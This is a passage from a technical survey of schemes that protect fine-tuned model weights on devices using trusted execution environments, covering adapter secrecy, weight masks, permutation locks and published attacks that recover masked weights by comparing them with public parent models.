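A simpler attack is possible when the backbone is public, as it was in all of these tests. The attacker ignores the damaged weights, downloads the original *W* and adds the adapter file from the device. In the example above, this gives 10 and 2 + 1 = 3, which matches the protected layer exactly. In a real model the match would be imperfect, but it should be close whenever the removed components are much larger than the adapter, because the key then consists almost entirely of *L* and nearly all of *AB* stays in the file. LoREnc therefore makes more sense for a foundation model that the provider has never published.

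The small slowdown also leaves out some overhead, because it was measured with a standard Android benchmarking app and covers only the arithmetic of a slightly larger adapter. If the TEE applies the key itself, data must cross the TEE's boundary at every protected layer, as it would for a shielded adapter. If the TEE passes the key to the ordinary processor, the attacker can read it there.

### Training a new adapter from the answers

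The backbone is public, so an attacker can attach a blank adapter to it and train that adapter on the protected model's answers. An attacker who does this may not need to break into the TEE.

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *StolenLoRA*. Their attacker knows the category names but has no real photographs of the right kind. A language model turns each name into varied descriptions, an image generator draws them, and the protected model classifies the results. To save queries, the attacker mainly submits images on which the attacker's new adapter is unsure or disagrees with the intended category.

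The table gives accuracy after 10,000 queries. In the last column, the attacker used a backbone of the same design but trained with a different method on a smaller set of images.

| Dataset | Protected model | Copy on the same backbone | Copy on a different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor67 (rooms) | 85.52% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 94.47% | 89.30% | 65.01% |
| Flowers102 | 98.66% | 87.46% | 61.16% |
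| Food101 | 91.07% | 80.57% | 44.53% |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 88.09% | 73.23% | 50.14% |

The best copy had 96.6% of the protected model's accuracy. The best result for attackers with a different backbone was 76.1%, although the paper's abstract appears to extend the 96.6% figure to them. Knowing the public parent model is therefore a large advantage, and keeping the adapter in a TEE does not remove it.

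The budget of 10,000 queries was generous, since CUBS200 has only about 6,000 training images and most papers on splitting limit queries to 1% of the training set's size. Some of the copy's accuracy also doesn't come from theft, because the backbone is already good at recognising objects and each generated image comes with an intended category.

The experiments by Xie and colleagues separate those effects better because they include a model the attacker trains alone. On the sentence task, that model reached 65.1% accuracy and the protected one 76.8%. An attacker who got the protected model's raw scores for 32 training examples and 512 public sentences built a copy that reached 75.0%. Without the public sentences, the copy reached only 62.0%.

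The attacker doesn't always need a collection of texts to ask about, either. QEDKS, one of the attacks Liu and colleagues compared, expands three initial questions into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups based on the answers.

### When hiding the adapter is still worthwhile

For a narrow task with well-known categories, a secret adapter delays a thief somewhat and forces them to make several hundred or several thousand queries. It gives more protection if the TEE limits those queries and returns as little as possible. When the bird classifier returned only labels, the accuracy of a copy trained on randomly chosen generated images fell from 75.35% to 67.00%. Wang and colleagues also tried switching at random between two adapters trained to give different confidence scores. This cut the accuracy of an older attack from 70.90% to 20.78%, but their own query-saving attack lost less than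 ten points.

An adapter is harder to copy when its value lies in answers that an outsider wouldn't think to ask for. If an adapter identifies 200 bird species, an attacker can generate useful pictures to query it with from the species' names alone. But a manufacturer's adapter for diagnosing faults in its own machines might cover hundreds of internal codes, and an attacker who has never seen those codes would learn little about them from ordinary questions.

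Protecting the training data can be another reason to keep an adapter secret. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) describes membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in the training data, against published adapters. The attacker has both the fine-tuned model and its public base model, whose name usually appears in the adapter's metadata. Hiding the adapter denies the attacker direct access to the fine-tuned weights, though the model's answers may still reveal information about the training data.

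Keeping the adapter secret doesn't help a company whose backbone is the valuable part. Li et al. (2024) argue that most TEE defences protect the weights for one task, while a thief may want a proprietary language model for its general abilities. Such a thief could ignore the adapter and fine-tune the exposed backbone for something else. The company therefore has to protect the backbone's large matrices too, even though the TEE is too slow to run them.

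## Masking the weights that run on an untrusted processor

If the TEE is too slow to multiply by a model's large weight matrices, the GPU can use a masked copy of them and the TEE can correct the results. In most such schemes, the TEE masks secret values at each layer, the GPU does the large multiplication, and the TEE removes the effect of the mask before applying the non-linear step.

### Slalom hides the data, not the weights

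Tramèr and Boneh designed this cycle for a cloud server, where Slalom hides the private data a customer sends from the server's owner. The owner often has the model already, so Slalom leaves the weights readable.

Slalom masks activations the same way as TEESlice. Before any data arrives, the TEE draws a random vector *r* and computes *u* = *rW*. When an input *x* arrives, the TEE sends *x* + *r* to the GPU instead and subtracts *u* from the result.

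The TEE can regenerate *r* from a short seed, but it needs a stored *u* for every layer of every future input. Slalom encrypts these values and keeps them in ordinary memory or on disk. It ran the VGG16 network 13 times as fast as the enclave could alone, or 10.7 times as fast when it also checked the GPU's results. For a version of MobileNet, a network designed for weak devices, the speed-ups were 5.0 and 4.1. MobileNet does little computation per layer, so masking and moving the data takes up more of the total time. All four speed-ups leave out the time spent preparing *u*.

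### Why a weight mask needs a pattern

Hiding the weights *W* by adding a random matrix *R* saves the TEE no work if *R* is dense (nearly all its entries are non-zero), because computing the correction *xR* takes as much work as the original product. Slalom, which masks the inputs instead, can compute its correction *rW* in advance, but *xR* can't be computed until the customer's data *x* arrives. The TEE also can't have the GPU compute *xR* openly, because anyone who sees *R* can subtract it from the masked weights.

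Zhou and colleagues therefore require masking and restoring together to take far less computation than the matrix product. Wang and colleagues call a scheme lightweight if restoring takes on the order of *nl* operations for a matrix of width *n* and *l* tokens (words or word fragments). At a width of 768, restoring would then take at most a few thousand operations per token, compared with 589,824 for the product.

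The TEE gets a shortcut like that only if the mask has some internal pattern, but an attacker can look for the same pattern.

### The four basic masks

Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes use only four kinds of mask. Two add a matrix to *W*, either a sparse matrix *S*, which is almost all zeros, or a low-rank matrix *L*, which is the product of two thin matrices *A* and *B*. The other two multiply *W* by a matrix that rescales its columns (*D*) or reorders them (*P*). The times in the table are for restoring the output of one 768 × 768 layer for 768 tokens.

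| Mask | GPU's matrix | How the TEE restores *xW* | Work per token at width 768 | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse addition | *W* + *S* | Subtract *xS* | One multiplication per altered weight | 7.43 ms |
| Low-rank addition | *W* + *AB* | Subtract (*xA*)*B* | 3,072 multiplications at rank 2 | 5.93 ms |
| Column scaling | *WD* | Divide each output by its scale | 768 divisions | 0.87 ms |
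| Column permutation | *WP* | Put the outputs back in order | No arithmetic | 4.12 ms |

The times don't closely follow the operation counts. Permutation needs no arithmetic but took almost five times as long as scaling, presumably because moving numbers in memory is also slow. The GPU took only about 0.24 ms to compute the whole product, so even the quickest restoring step took longer than the multiplication it corrects. The masks can still be worthwhile, because the alternative is for the TEE to compute the product itself, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how long that takes for this layer. Their TEE code was written in Python, which may have slowed it down.

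Each mask is easy to follow on a small example. Let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let *x* be (1, 2), so that the correct product *xW* is (2, 7):

- **Sparse addition.** Adding 4 to the 0 in the bottom row of *W* makes the GPU return (10, 7). The TEE subtracts 2 × 4 = 8 from the first number.
- **Low-rank addition.** Multiplying the column (1, −1) by the row (3, 2) gives a mask with the rows (3, 2) and (−3, −2). The GPU returns (−1, 5). The TEE multiplies *x* by the column to get 1 − 2 = −1, multiplies that by the row to get (−3, −2), and subtracts it.
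- **Column scaling.** With scales of 5 and 0.5, the GPU returns (10, 3.5). The TEE divides by 5 and by 0.5.
- **Column permutation.** With the columns swapped, the GPU returns (7, 2), and the TEE swaps the two numbers back.

In these examples, the GPU receives the true *x*. A real scheme usually hides *x* as well, as Slalom does, and the two kinds of mask are easy to combine. With the scaled matrix and *r* = (3, 1), the TEE prepares the correction (30, 3). The GPU receives (4, 3) and returns (40, 6.5). Subtracting the correction leaves (10, 3.5), and dividing by the scales gives (2, 7).

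### Sparse masks and NNSplitter

A sparse mask needs very little secure memory. In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) changed 275 of the more than 11 million weights in a ResNet-18, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, no better than random guessing.

NNSplitter alters only weights whose original values lie close to a chosen constant *c*. The TEE can store *c* and the positions of the altered weights, and use *c* in place of every original value. Identifying one weight among 11 million takes 24 bits, so the positions of 275 weights fit in less than a kilobyte. The restored weights are slightly wrong, but the permitted range around *c* is narrow enough to preserve the model's accuracy.

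NNSplitter uses reinforcement learning to choose where to change the weights. A controller picks filters (the sets of weights that each produce one output channel of a convolution), and an optimiser alters some of their weights. The controller earns a higher reward the further the model's accuracy falls. The altered values stay within the model's normal range, so an attacker can't find them just by looking for extreme values, and the changes span several layers to make retraining harder.

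More than 99.99% of the weights are still readable, though, which is why the repair described earlier needed only a public parent model.

### Low-rank masks and LoRO

LoRO, by Xiong and colleagues, uses a low-rank mask because it can change every weight. This matters because their attack on earlier schemes relied on the statistical resemblance between masked weights and public ones.

Memory was a second obstacle. Xiong and colleagues say client devices usually limit secure memory to 128 MB, while the masks for a language model with 7 billion parameters could take several gigabytes. LoRO builds the masks for all the model's layers from a few shared factors, which reduces the memory needed to tens of megabytes. It needs no retraining and loses no accuracy. On average, inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times as long when the whole model ran in the TEE.

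LoRO's stealing score of 0.94 times the black-box figure came from an attack that looked for a resemblance to the public weights, the feature a dense mask hides best. The later attack by Zhou and colleagues succeeded by exploiting the mask's low rank.

Sharing factors between layers might create another weakness, because an attacker who worked out the factors from one layer would know much of what they needed for the rest. How much this matters depends on how LoRO combines the factors.

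### Scaling in SOTER and TSQP

SOTER uses the simplest kind of scaling. It multiplies the weights of each offloaded layer by a single secret number, and the TEE divides the result by the same number.

If *μ* is positive, max(0, *μx*) = *μ* max(0, *x*), so scaling the input to a ReLU by *μ* scales its output by the same factor. The GPU can therefore run several layers in a row, including the ReLU steps between them, and the TEE divides once by the product of their scales. This avoids many transfers between the GPU and the TEE.

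Shen and colleagues noticed that scaling only the GPU layers would let an attacker recover the scales. Suppose a layer's true output is (6, −2) and its scale is 5, so the GPU returns (30, −10). The TEE divides by 5, applies ReLU and sends (6, 0) to the next GPU layer. An attacker who sees both 30 and 6 can divide them to get 5. SOTER therefore gives the layers inside the TEE secret scales too. If the ReLU layer's scale is 3, the TEE sends (18, 0), and the attacker learns only the ratio of the two scales, 5 to 3.

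SOTER also changes each scale every *n*² inferences for a matrix of size *n*. Shen and colleagues take this limit from the theory of the Hill cipher, which is based on matrix multiplication. Counting inferences may be the wrong way to set the limit, because an attacker with the public parent model can estimate the scale without querying the model. Multiplying a whole matrix by one number leaves the ratios between its weights intact, so the general size of the weights reveals the approximate scale.

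SOTER uses the same arithmetic to detect, with little computation, a GPU that returns false results. For each offloaded layer, the TEE prepares ten test inputs with known outputs. It mixes some of these inputs at random to make new tests. Because the layer is linear, mixing the known outputs in the same proportions gives the correct output for each new test. The tests resemble ordinary data, so an attacker can't easily recognise them and return correct results only for those. Ten tests caught tampering with a probability of 99.9%.

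TSQP, a 2025 scheme, hides scales that the model already has. Many models on small devices are *quantised*, which means they store weights as small integers and multiply by a scale afterwards. A model might store the weights 0.6 and −0.2 as 3 and −1, with a scale of 0.2. TSQP gives the GPU the integers and keeps the scale in the TEE. Restoring the correct results adds almost no arithmetic, because a quantised model must apply the scale anyway.

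Hiding the scaling factor 0.2 achieves little by itself, since 3 and −1 have the same ratio as 0.6 and −0.2. According to Wang and colleagues, TSQP also trains a separate set of weights for the GPU that is deliberately unlike the original. Zhou and colleagues class TSQP as column scaling, which describes the arithmetic at the boundary between the secure hardware and the GPU but leaves out this training step.

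Several designs use permutation, including TransLinkGuard, which passes reordered activations from one transformer layer to the next.

### Why combining masks gives only one form

Designers can stack these masks in any order and as often as the TEE can afford. Zhou and colleagues proved that every affordable combination can be rewritten as

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*DP*

The proof moves all the scalings and permutations to the right-hand end. Two scalings in a row combine into one scaling, and two permutations into one permutation. A permutation followed by a scaling equals a different scaling followed by the same permutation. For example, swapping two columns and then multiplying them by 5 and 0.5 is the same as multiplying them by 0.5 and 5 and then swapping them.

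The additive masks stay sparse or low-rank after this rearrangement, because rescaling or reordering a matrix's columns keeps a sparse matrix sparse and doesn't raise the rank of a low-rank one. Suppose a designer scales the columns of *W* by 5 and 0.5, then adds the low-rank mask from the example, the column (1, −1) times the row (3, 2). Adding the column (1, −1) times the row (0.6, 4) before the scaling gives the same matrix. A few sparse masks add up to one sparse mask, and a few low-rank masks add up to one low-rank mask. If there are too many, the sum becomes dense or its rank becomes high, and the TEE can no longer remove it with little computation.

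With all four masks from the example applied, the GPU returns (2.5, 35). The TEE swaps the numbers, divides by the scales to get (7, 5), and subtracts (8, 0) and (−3, −2), which leaves (2, 7).

The general formula makes new schemes much easier to judge, because a design that looks complicated may still be a special case of it. ArrowCloak, for instance, combines a low-rank mask, scaling and permutation, so it is the same formula without *S*. An attack on the general formula also threatens the whole family, so a designer who wants to escape such an attack needs an operation that the formula doesn't include.

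### ShadowNet lets the GPU compute its own mask

*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), one of the schemes that Zhang and colleagues broke using public weights, partly avoids the overhead of a random mask. It has the GPU compute the mask's effect without disclosing which part of the work is the mask.

ShadowNet multiplies each filter by a secret scale, adds a random filter to it, and shuffles the masked filters together with the random ones. In the example, the columns of *W* are (2, 0) and (1, 3). With scales of 5 and 0.5 and the random filter (4, −1), they become (14, −1) and (4.5, 0.5). The GPU gets these two and the random filter in a secret order, and returns 12, 5.5 and 2 for the input (1, 2). The TEE has the order, so it can identify the 2 as the random filter's output and compute (12 − 2)/5 = 2 and (5.5 − 2)/0.5 = 7.

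The TEE needs only a subtraction and a division for each output. To limit the extra work on the GPU, many real filters share each random filter. In the main configuration, a layer with 64 real filters gets 12 random ones, so the GPU does about 19% more work. A higher ratio of random to real filters would protect the weights better but run more slowly. Depthwise convolutions, a type that needs less computation and that MobileNet relies on, get only scaling and shuffling.

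ShadowNet increased the running time of five image models by 60% to 160% on a development board with a phone processor. Rounding reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

Zhou and colleagues leave ShadowNet out of their family because it exposes information about its mask to the GPU, but its masked filters do fit the formula. If 64 filters share 12 random ones, the mask has a rank of at most 12, however dense it is. The formula doesn't account for the 12 extra filters, which let an attacker subtract the mask after working out which filters are random.

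### GroupCover mixes the columns

After scaling and permutation, each masked column still comes from a single original column. In *GroupCover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead replace the columns with mixtures of them. They report that an attacker could recover about 97% of a model protected by earlier schemes, which they attribute to the limited randomness of those schemes' masks.

For example, the GPU might receive the sum of the two columns of *W*, which is (3, 3), and the first column plus twice the second, which is (4, 6). For the input (1, 2), it returns 9 and 16. The TEE subtracts 9 from 16 to get the second output, 7, and then subtracts 7 from 9 to get the first output, 2.

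The TEE has to undo a full mixing matrix for each group, which takes a lot of computation when the groups are large. With *k* equal groups, restoring takes 1/*k* of the work of the original product. At a width of 768 with eight groups, that is 73,728 multiplications per token, 96 times as many as scaling requires. Wang and colleagues therefore don't count GroupCover as lightweight.

GroupCover's reported overhead is only 19% compared with an unprotected model. This is hard to reconcile with the TensorShield experiments, in which running ResNet18 with GroupCover was slower than running the whole model in the TEE. The overhead probably depends heavily on the hardware and software, so a provider would have to measure it on its own devices.

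GroupCover's reported protection is close to the black-box level. Zhou and colleagues agree that mixing can hide more than the lightweight masks do, but they point out that GroupCover doesn't choose its groups at random. It groups columns by the distance between them, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so the public parent model may help an attacker guess which columns were grouped together.

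### Phantom and ConvShatter

Two newer designs for image classifiers seem at first to go beyond the four masks. One, *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025), uses reinforcement learning to add small obfuscation layers to the network rather than only altering existing ones. A sensitivity test selects the layers where this does the most damage, which limits the traffic between the TEE and the GPU. On a machine with a newer version of SGX, inference took 35% less time than with a recent competing scheme.

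Without authorisation, the model's accuracy falls to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, which is no better than guessing. NNSplitter also reduced accuracy to that level on CIFAR-10, but an attacker with the public parent model still defeated it. Phantom's average of 6.99% for model-stealing attacks is more relevant, but such a low figure suggests that the attacker started from the badly damaged model instead of a public one.

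*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes ConvShatter, a scheme that splits each filter into a "damaged" filter and a weighted sum of a few random filters shared across the layer. The GPU runs the damaged filters, the shared filters and some decoys in shuffled order. The TEE keeps the coefficients of the sum and uses them to add the missing part back to each output.

This method is similar to the earlier masks, though it looks different. In the paper's printed algorithm, the sum is the same for every filter in a layer, so ConvShatter subtracts one fixed filter from all of them. This is a low-rank mask, with rank 1. If the fixed filter is (1, 2), the columns (2, 0) and (1, 3) become (1, −2) and (0, 1). The difference between the two columns is (1, −3) both before and after masking. An attacker who could undo the shuffling would therefore know how all the filters in a layer differ, and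 would lack only the subtracted filter. Comparing the masked filters with those of the public parent model should give a good estimate of it.

ConvShatter's reported results are much better than GroupCover's. The attacker's accuracy averaged 0.56 times the black-box figure, compared with 1.14 times for GroupCover, and ConvShatter kept 71% of the baseline speed, compared with 56%. However, a score that far below 1 again suggests the attack had a poor starting point, and the paper is visibly a draft, since its abstract still contains a note to replace a placeholder figure. ConvShatter also works only on convolutions. Zheng and colleagues leave the attention layers of transformers to future work, so it can't yet protect a language model.

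## Locking transformers with secret permutations

A permutation lock changes the order of the rows or columns in a model's weight matrices and keeps the correct order in the TEE. A thief who copies the reordered model gets nonsense from it. With the column permutation described above, the TEE has to correct the output of every protected matrix. Transformers can be locked with less work for the TEE, because reordered data can pass through most of a layer if the matrices along the way are reordered to match.

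### What a transformer layer does

A transformer layer has two parts. The *attention* part multiplies each token's activation by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of other tokens to weight their values, then multiplies the weighted sum by a fourth matrix, the output projection. The *feed-forward* part multiplies the result by one matrix, applies a non-linear step such as ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix.

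A *residual path* adds each part's input to its output. In the classic design, the layer then normalises the sum by subtracting the mean, dividing by the spread, and applying a trained scale and offset at each position.

None of these steps depends on a particular order. Addition works as long as both lists have the same order, and (2, 1, 3) has the same mean and spread as (3, 2, 1). The provider can reorder the trained scales, offsets and matrix rows in advance to match the data's order.

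### A lock with three numbers

Suppose the input *x* is (2, 1, 3) and the matrix *W* has the rows (1, 0), (4, −1) and (2, 5). The correct product *xW* is (12, 14). The provider chooses the secret order "third, first, second" and ships the rows as (2, 5), (1, 0) and (4, −1).

With the right key, the TEE rearranges the input to (3, 2, 1). The first output is 3×2 + 2×1 + 1×4 = 12 and the second is 3×5 + 2×0 + 1×(−1) = 14, as before. If a thief feeds in the original (2, 1, 3), the locked matrix returns (17, 7). A wrong key that swaps the first two numbers gives (16, 2).

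In symbols, a permutation π is a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Its transpose, πᵀ, reverses it, so the two cancel:

(*x*π)(πᵀ*W*) = *xW*

### One activation through TransLinkGuard

TransLinkGuard, by Li and colleagues, gives each layer *i* its own secret permutation, πᵢ. An activation arrives as *x*πᵢ and goes through six steps:

1. The GPU multiplies *x*πᵢ by the query, key and value matrices, whose rows match that order. The permutations cancel, leaving the true queries, keys and values.
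2. The GPU computes attention as usual. The output projection has its columns in the order πᵢ, so its result is reordered again. The GPU adds *x*πᵢ from the residual path and normalises the sum to get *y*πᵢ.
3. The GPU multiplies *y*πᵢ by the first feed-forward matrix, where the permutation cancels once more. After ReLU, the GPU holds the true activation *a*.
4. The TEE adds a random mask *m* to *a*, puts the sum in the next layer's order and returns (*a* + *m*)πᵢ₊₁.
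5. The GPU multiplies this by the second feed-forward matrix, *V*, whose rows have the same order. The result is *aV* + *mV*.
6. The TEE subtracts *mV*, which it has in advance. It changes the residual *y* from the order πᵢ to πᵢ₊₁, adds *aV* in the same order, normalises, and sends the result to the next layer.

The last step authorises the next layer to work, because that layer needs data in the order πᵢ₊₁ and only the TEE can convert from one order to the other.

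The mask hides the order from the GPU. If *a* is (2, 0, 1) and the TEE only reorders it, returning (1, 2, 0), an attacker can read off the permutation. With the mask (5, 3, 4), the sum is (7, 3, 5) and the attacker sees (5, 7, 3), which any of the six orders could have produced with a suitable mask. The permutation also hides the mask. Without the permutation, an attacker could subtract *a* to find *m*, remove *mV* from the GPU's product, and compare the layer's true output with the reordered version.

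The published equations treat every matrix as square, but real feed-forward parts are wider in the middle. In LLaMA-3 8B, *a* has 14,336 numbers and the layer's output has 4,096, so one permutation can't reorder both. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes a version that uses two secret permutations per layer and, like TEESlice, does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes the mask a true one-time pad. Reusing precomputed noise, to avoid preparing a new *mV* each time, lets an attacker recover the permutations.

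### Why a huge number of keys is not enough

A list of *d* numbers has *d*! = *d* × (*d* − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Three numbers have six, but at a width of 4,096 the count has 13,020 digits. Li and colleagues argue that recovering the permuted weights is impossible because a guess at one layer's permutation is right with probability 1/*d*!.

This rules out trying every key, but an attacker may not have to guess the whole order at once. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because the substitution preserves letter frequencies. Similarly, a permutation moves the rows or columns of a matrix but leaves their contents the same. If the attacker can recognise individual rows, for instance by comparing them with the public parent model, they can recover the order one row at a time. Comparing 4,096 rows with 4,096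 candidates takes about 16.8 million comparisons, which is little work for a computer.

More keys do help against some attacks. *LLA* (2025) describes a related lock built into the accelerator chip, and reports that permuting larger groups made the lock harder to break but required a longer key. Permutation also resisted attack better than an older lock based on negation. In some settings, an attacker using gradients recovered every key bit of a 4-billion-parameter Llama model locked by negation. But that attacker starts with a guess at the key and gradually improves it, whereas an attacker who can recognise rows doesn't need to search this way.

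### How TransLinkGuard did in its own tests

Li and colleagues tested five models, from RoBERTa to LLaMA2-7B. Their attacker copied the locked weights and trained the copy on less than 1% of the original training data. The copy's accuracy averaged 1.01 times that of a black-box attacker, compared with 2.50 times when the model was unprotected. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, the copy of LLaMA2-7B scored 0.47%, compared with 1.04% for the black-box attacker and 42.68% with no protection. The defence did worst with GPT-2 on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the copy scored 47.81% and the black-box attacker 35.17%.

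A second attacker knew how the lock worked and tried to replace the authorisation step by training a new second feed-forward matrix and normalisation for the layers, keeping the other weights fixed. The attacker's copy of LLaMA2-7B scored 5.29% on GSM8k, still far below the original. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to how much the attacker had to relearn, about a third of the network's parameters.

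The lock changed the protected models' accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, which Li and colleagues attributed to rounding. The TEE performed less than 0.1% of the computation, not counting the preparation of *mV*. They did not measure running time.

Neither attacker tested the lock's main weakness, which is that the secret order can be worked out by comparing the locked weights with a public model. Wang and colleagues later did this successfully. The black-box baseline was also weak, because that attacker knew only the model's architecture and did not start from the public parent.

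### CoreGuard's single permutation

TransLinkGuard needs the TEE between every pair of layers because each layer uses a different permutation. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses one permutation for all the locked layers. It also arranges the columns of the second feed-forward matrix in that order, so the matrix's output is ready for the next layer without the TEE. The TEE authorises the data once per pass through the model, using the same masking steps as before.

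The table shows what this saves for LLaMA3-8B with a 128-token input.

| Design | Transfers between TEE and GPU | Data moved | Share of computation in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | 448 | 1.31 GB | 26.15% |
| TransLinkGuard | 155 | 636 MB | 0.0079% |
| CoreGuard | 5 | 20.5 MB | 0.00025% |

Each authorisation takes five transfers. The TEE receives *a*, returns it masked, receives the GPU's product, receives the residual, and sends back the reordered result. TransLinkGuard repeats this at the 31 junctions between 32 layers, for a total of 155 transfers.

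Li and colleagues give TrustZone's transfer speed as 1 GB per second. At that speed, moving the data would take about 0.64 seconds with TransLinkGuard and 0.02 seconds with CoreGuard. They count this delay for every token the model generates. But a model that stores the keys and values of earlier tokens processes the whole prompt only once, and then one new token at a time. TransLinkGuard would move only about 5 MB for each later token, so CoreGuard's time saving matters most at the start of a reply.

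CoreGuard places the authorisation halfway through the model and locks only the layers after it. The locked layers all use the same new order, so they still work together, and an attacker only needs to reconnect them to the readable layers. If the authorisation is near the beginning or end, the attacker can do this by retraining a layer or so. Li and colleagues found that the stolen model's accuracy fell markedly when they moved the authorisation to the middle, where the attacker has to restore about half of the parameters.

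In their main tests, Li and colleagues gave the attacker a task's entire training set. The attacker's accuracy averaged 1.17 times that of a black-box attacker, compared with 9.58 times for an unprotected model and 1.18 times when the TEE ran the later layers itself. A copy used without the TEE or further training scored 0% on every task. They also trained a substitute for the secret permutation, which never scored above 3.5%. A new feed-forward block trained to replace the authorisation reached at most 13.5%, on a task where the black-box attacker scored 12%.

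The results for ShadowNet suggest that the main attack in the CoreGuard experiments was too weak to test a permutation lock. ShadowNet scored 1.09 there, which looks like nearly perfect protection. In the earlier TransLinkGuard experiments, Li and colleagues gave the attacker weights already decoded by a known method, and ShadowNet scored 2.23, close to no protection. The models, tasks and amounts of data also differed, but decoding the weights before training probably explains most of the change. Such an attack would do more damage to CoreGuard than to TransLinkGuard, because one recovered permutation unlocks every layer of CoreGuard.

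### Does the lock rest on a hard problem?

Li and colleagues also argue that recovering CoreGuard's permutation amounts to solving *Learning with Errors* (LWE), a problem that many modern encryption schemes rely on. In LWE, the solver must find secret numbers from many linear equations that contain small random errors. The equations use only remainders after division by a fixed number.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* examines a similar claim about ArrowCloak and finds the reasoning backwards. To prove that a lock is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, its designer must show that anyone who could break the lock could also solve LWE, and writing the lock's equation so that it looks like LWE does not show this.

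The same objection applies to CoreGuard, and its argument has another gap. Li and colleagues treat the fixed number as so large that they can ignore it, which removes the remainders. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* cites a proof by Bootle and colleagues that, under mild conditions, LWE without remainders is easy to solve with least-squares regression. This removes the reason for thinking that an attack on CoreGuard must be hard to find, though it doesn't by itself provide one.

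### KV-Shield hides conversations

*A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses permutations to protect what the user says to the model. Language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. A malicious app that reads this data from the GPU's fast shared memory can feed it into the same open model and reconstruct the conversation.

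KV-Shield reorders the columns of the query, key and value matrices, so the cache holds reordered data. Attention still works because it multiplies matching entries of a query and a key and adds the results, and the order of the entries doesn't change the sum. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 4) give 11, and so do (2, 1) and (4, 3). The TEE then restores the order of the attention result.

The published derivation treats attention as a single unit. Real models divide it into heads (32 in LLaMA2-7B), so a working version would have to keep each head's numbers together. Restoring the result took 4.3 seconds per layer at a width of 4,096, using simple, unoptimised code in an emulated TEE. Yang and colleagues consider this too slow for real-time use.

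*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) points out that an attacker can recover the permutation by comparing the reordered weights with the originals. KV-Shield's designers assume the attacker is an app that can identify the open model but can't read the GPU's main memory. Their scheme may therefore stop such an app, but it would not stop the device's owner, who can read that memory.

### What the locks leave visible

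All three designs reveal the model's architecture and the value of every weight, since a permutation changes only the weights' positions. They also leave some matrices in their original order and some activations readable.

| Design | Weights in their original order | Activations the GPU sees in their true order |
|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | The first layer except its second feed-forward matrix, and the last layer's second feed-forward matrix | Queries, keys, values and *a* in every layer |
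| CoreGuard | Roughly the first half of the model | Everything before the authorisation, then queries, keys, values and *a* |
| KV-Shield | Everything except the query, key and value matrices | Each layer's input and its feed-forward activations |

TransLinkGuard has these exceptions because its first and last permutations leave the order unchanged, which lets the model accept ordinary input and produce ordinary output. KV-Shield is designed to hide the keys and values that TransLinkGuard leaves readable, so a provider could lock a model with TransLinkGuard and still leave the user's conversation exposed to other software on the device.

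## Recovering masked weights

Scaling masks and permutation locks change the length or the position of a matrix's columns, but each column still points in its original direction. An attacker can therefore recognise the columns by comparing them with those of the public parent model. *Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., USENIX Security 2025) demonstrated this with an attack called ArrowMatch and proposed ArrowCloak, a mask that hides the directions. In August and September 2026, two other groups broke ArrowCloak in different ways.

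### Matching columns by direction

A column of weights is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as an arrow with a length and a direction. Multiplying the column by a positive number changes only the arrow's length, and reordering the matrix moves whole arrows around without turning them. The usual measure of how closely two arrows agree in direction is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

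Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

Suppose the device holds the masked column (30, 40), and the public parent has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4, −3). The masked column's cosine is about 0.9996 with the first and exactly 0 with the second, so it must be the fine-tuned version of (3.1, 3.9). The attacker then estimates the scale by comparing lengths. The masked column has length 50 and the public one about 4.98, so the attacker divides the masked column by their ratio, roughly 10, and gets (2.99, 3.99). If the private column was (3, 4), this estimate is off by less than half a percent.

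Columns in real models are just as easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues calculated one minus the cosine between the private columns of fine-tuned models and public columns. The average was 0.0006 (an angle of about 2 degrees) for a column's own public counterpart, 0.80 (about 78 degrees) for the next closest public column and 0.995 (nearly 90 degrees) for a random one. By these figures, even if fine-tuning turned a column by 45 degrees, it would usually still be closer to its own counterpart than to any other.

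ArrowMatch finds the closest public column for each masked one and estimates the scales from the columns' lengths. It then trains the resulting model on labels from the protected model, using less than 1% of the original training data. In tests on ViT-Base, BERT-Base and GPT2-Base, it restored at least 99.98% of the columns to their correct positions.

The table gives the attacker's accuracy relative to the black-box baseline, averaged over 12 combinations of model and task. The largest model was GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. Tempo, a scheme for training in the cloud, combines scaling with permutation.

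| Scheme | Training on the masked weights as they are | ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | 0.62× | 1.68× |
| TSQP | 0.62× | 1.64× |
| TransLinkGuard | 0.68× | 1.68× |
| Tempo | 0.62× | 1.68× |
| ShadowNet | 0.65× | 1.67× |

ArrowMatch averaged 1.67 times the black-box accuracy across the five schemes, compared with 1.70 for an attacker who could read every weight. The middle column helps explain why the schemes had looked safe. Their designers often tested them against an attacker who trained directly on the masked weights, which are a worse starting point than the public model.

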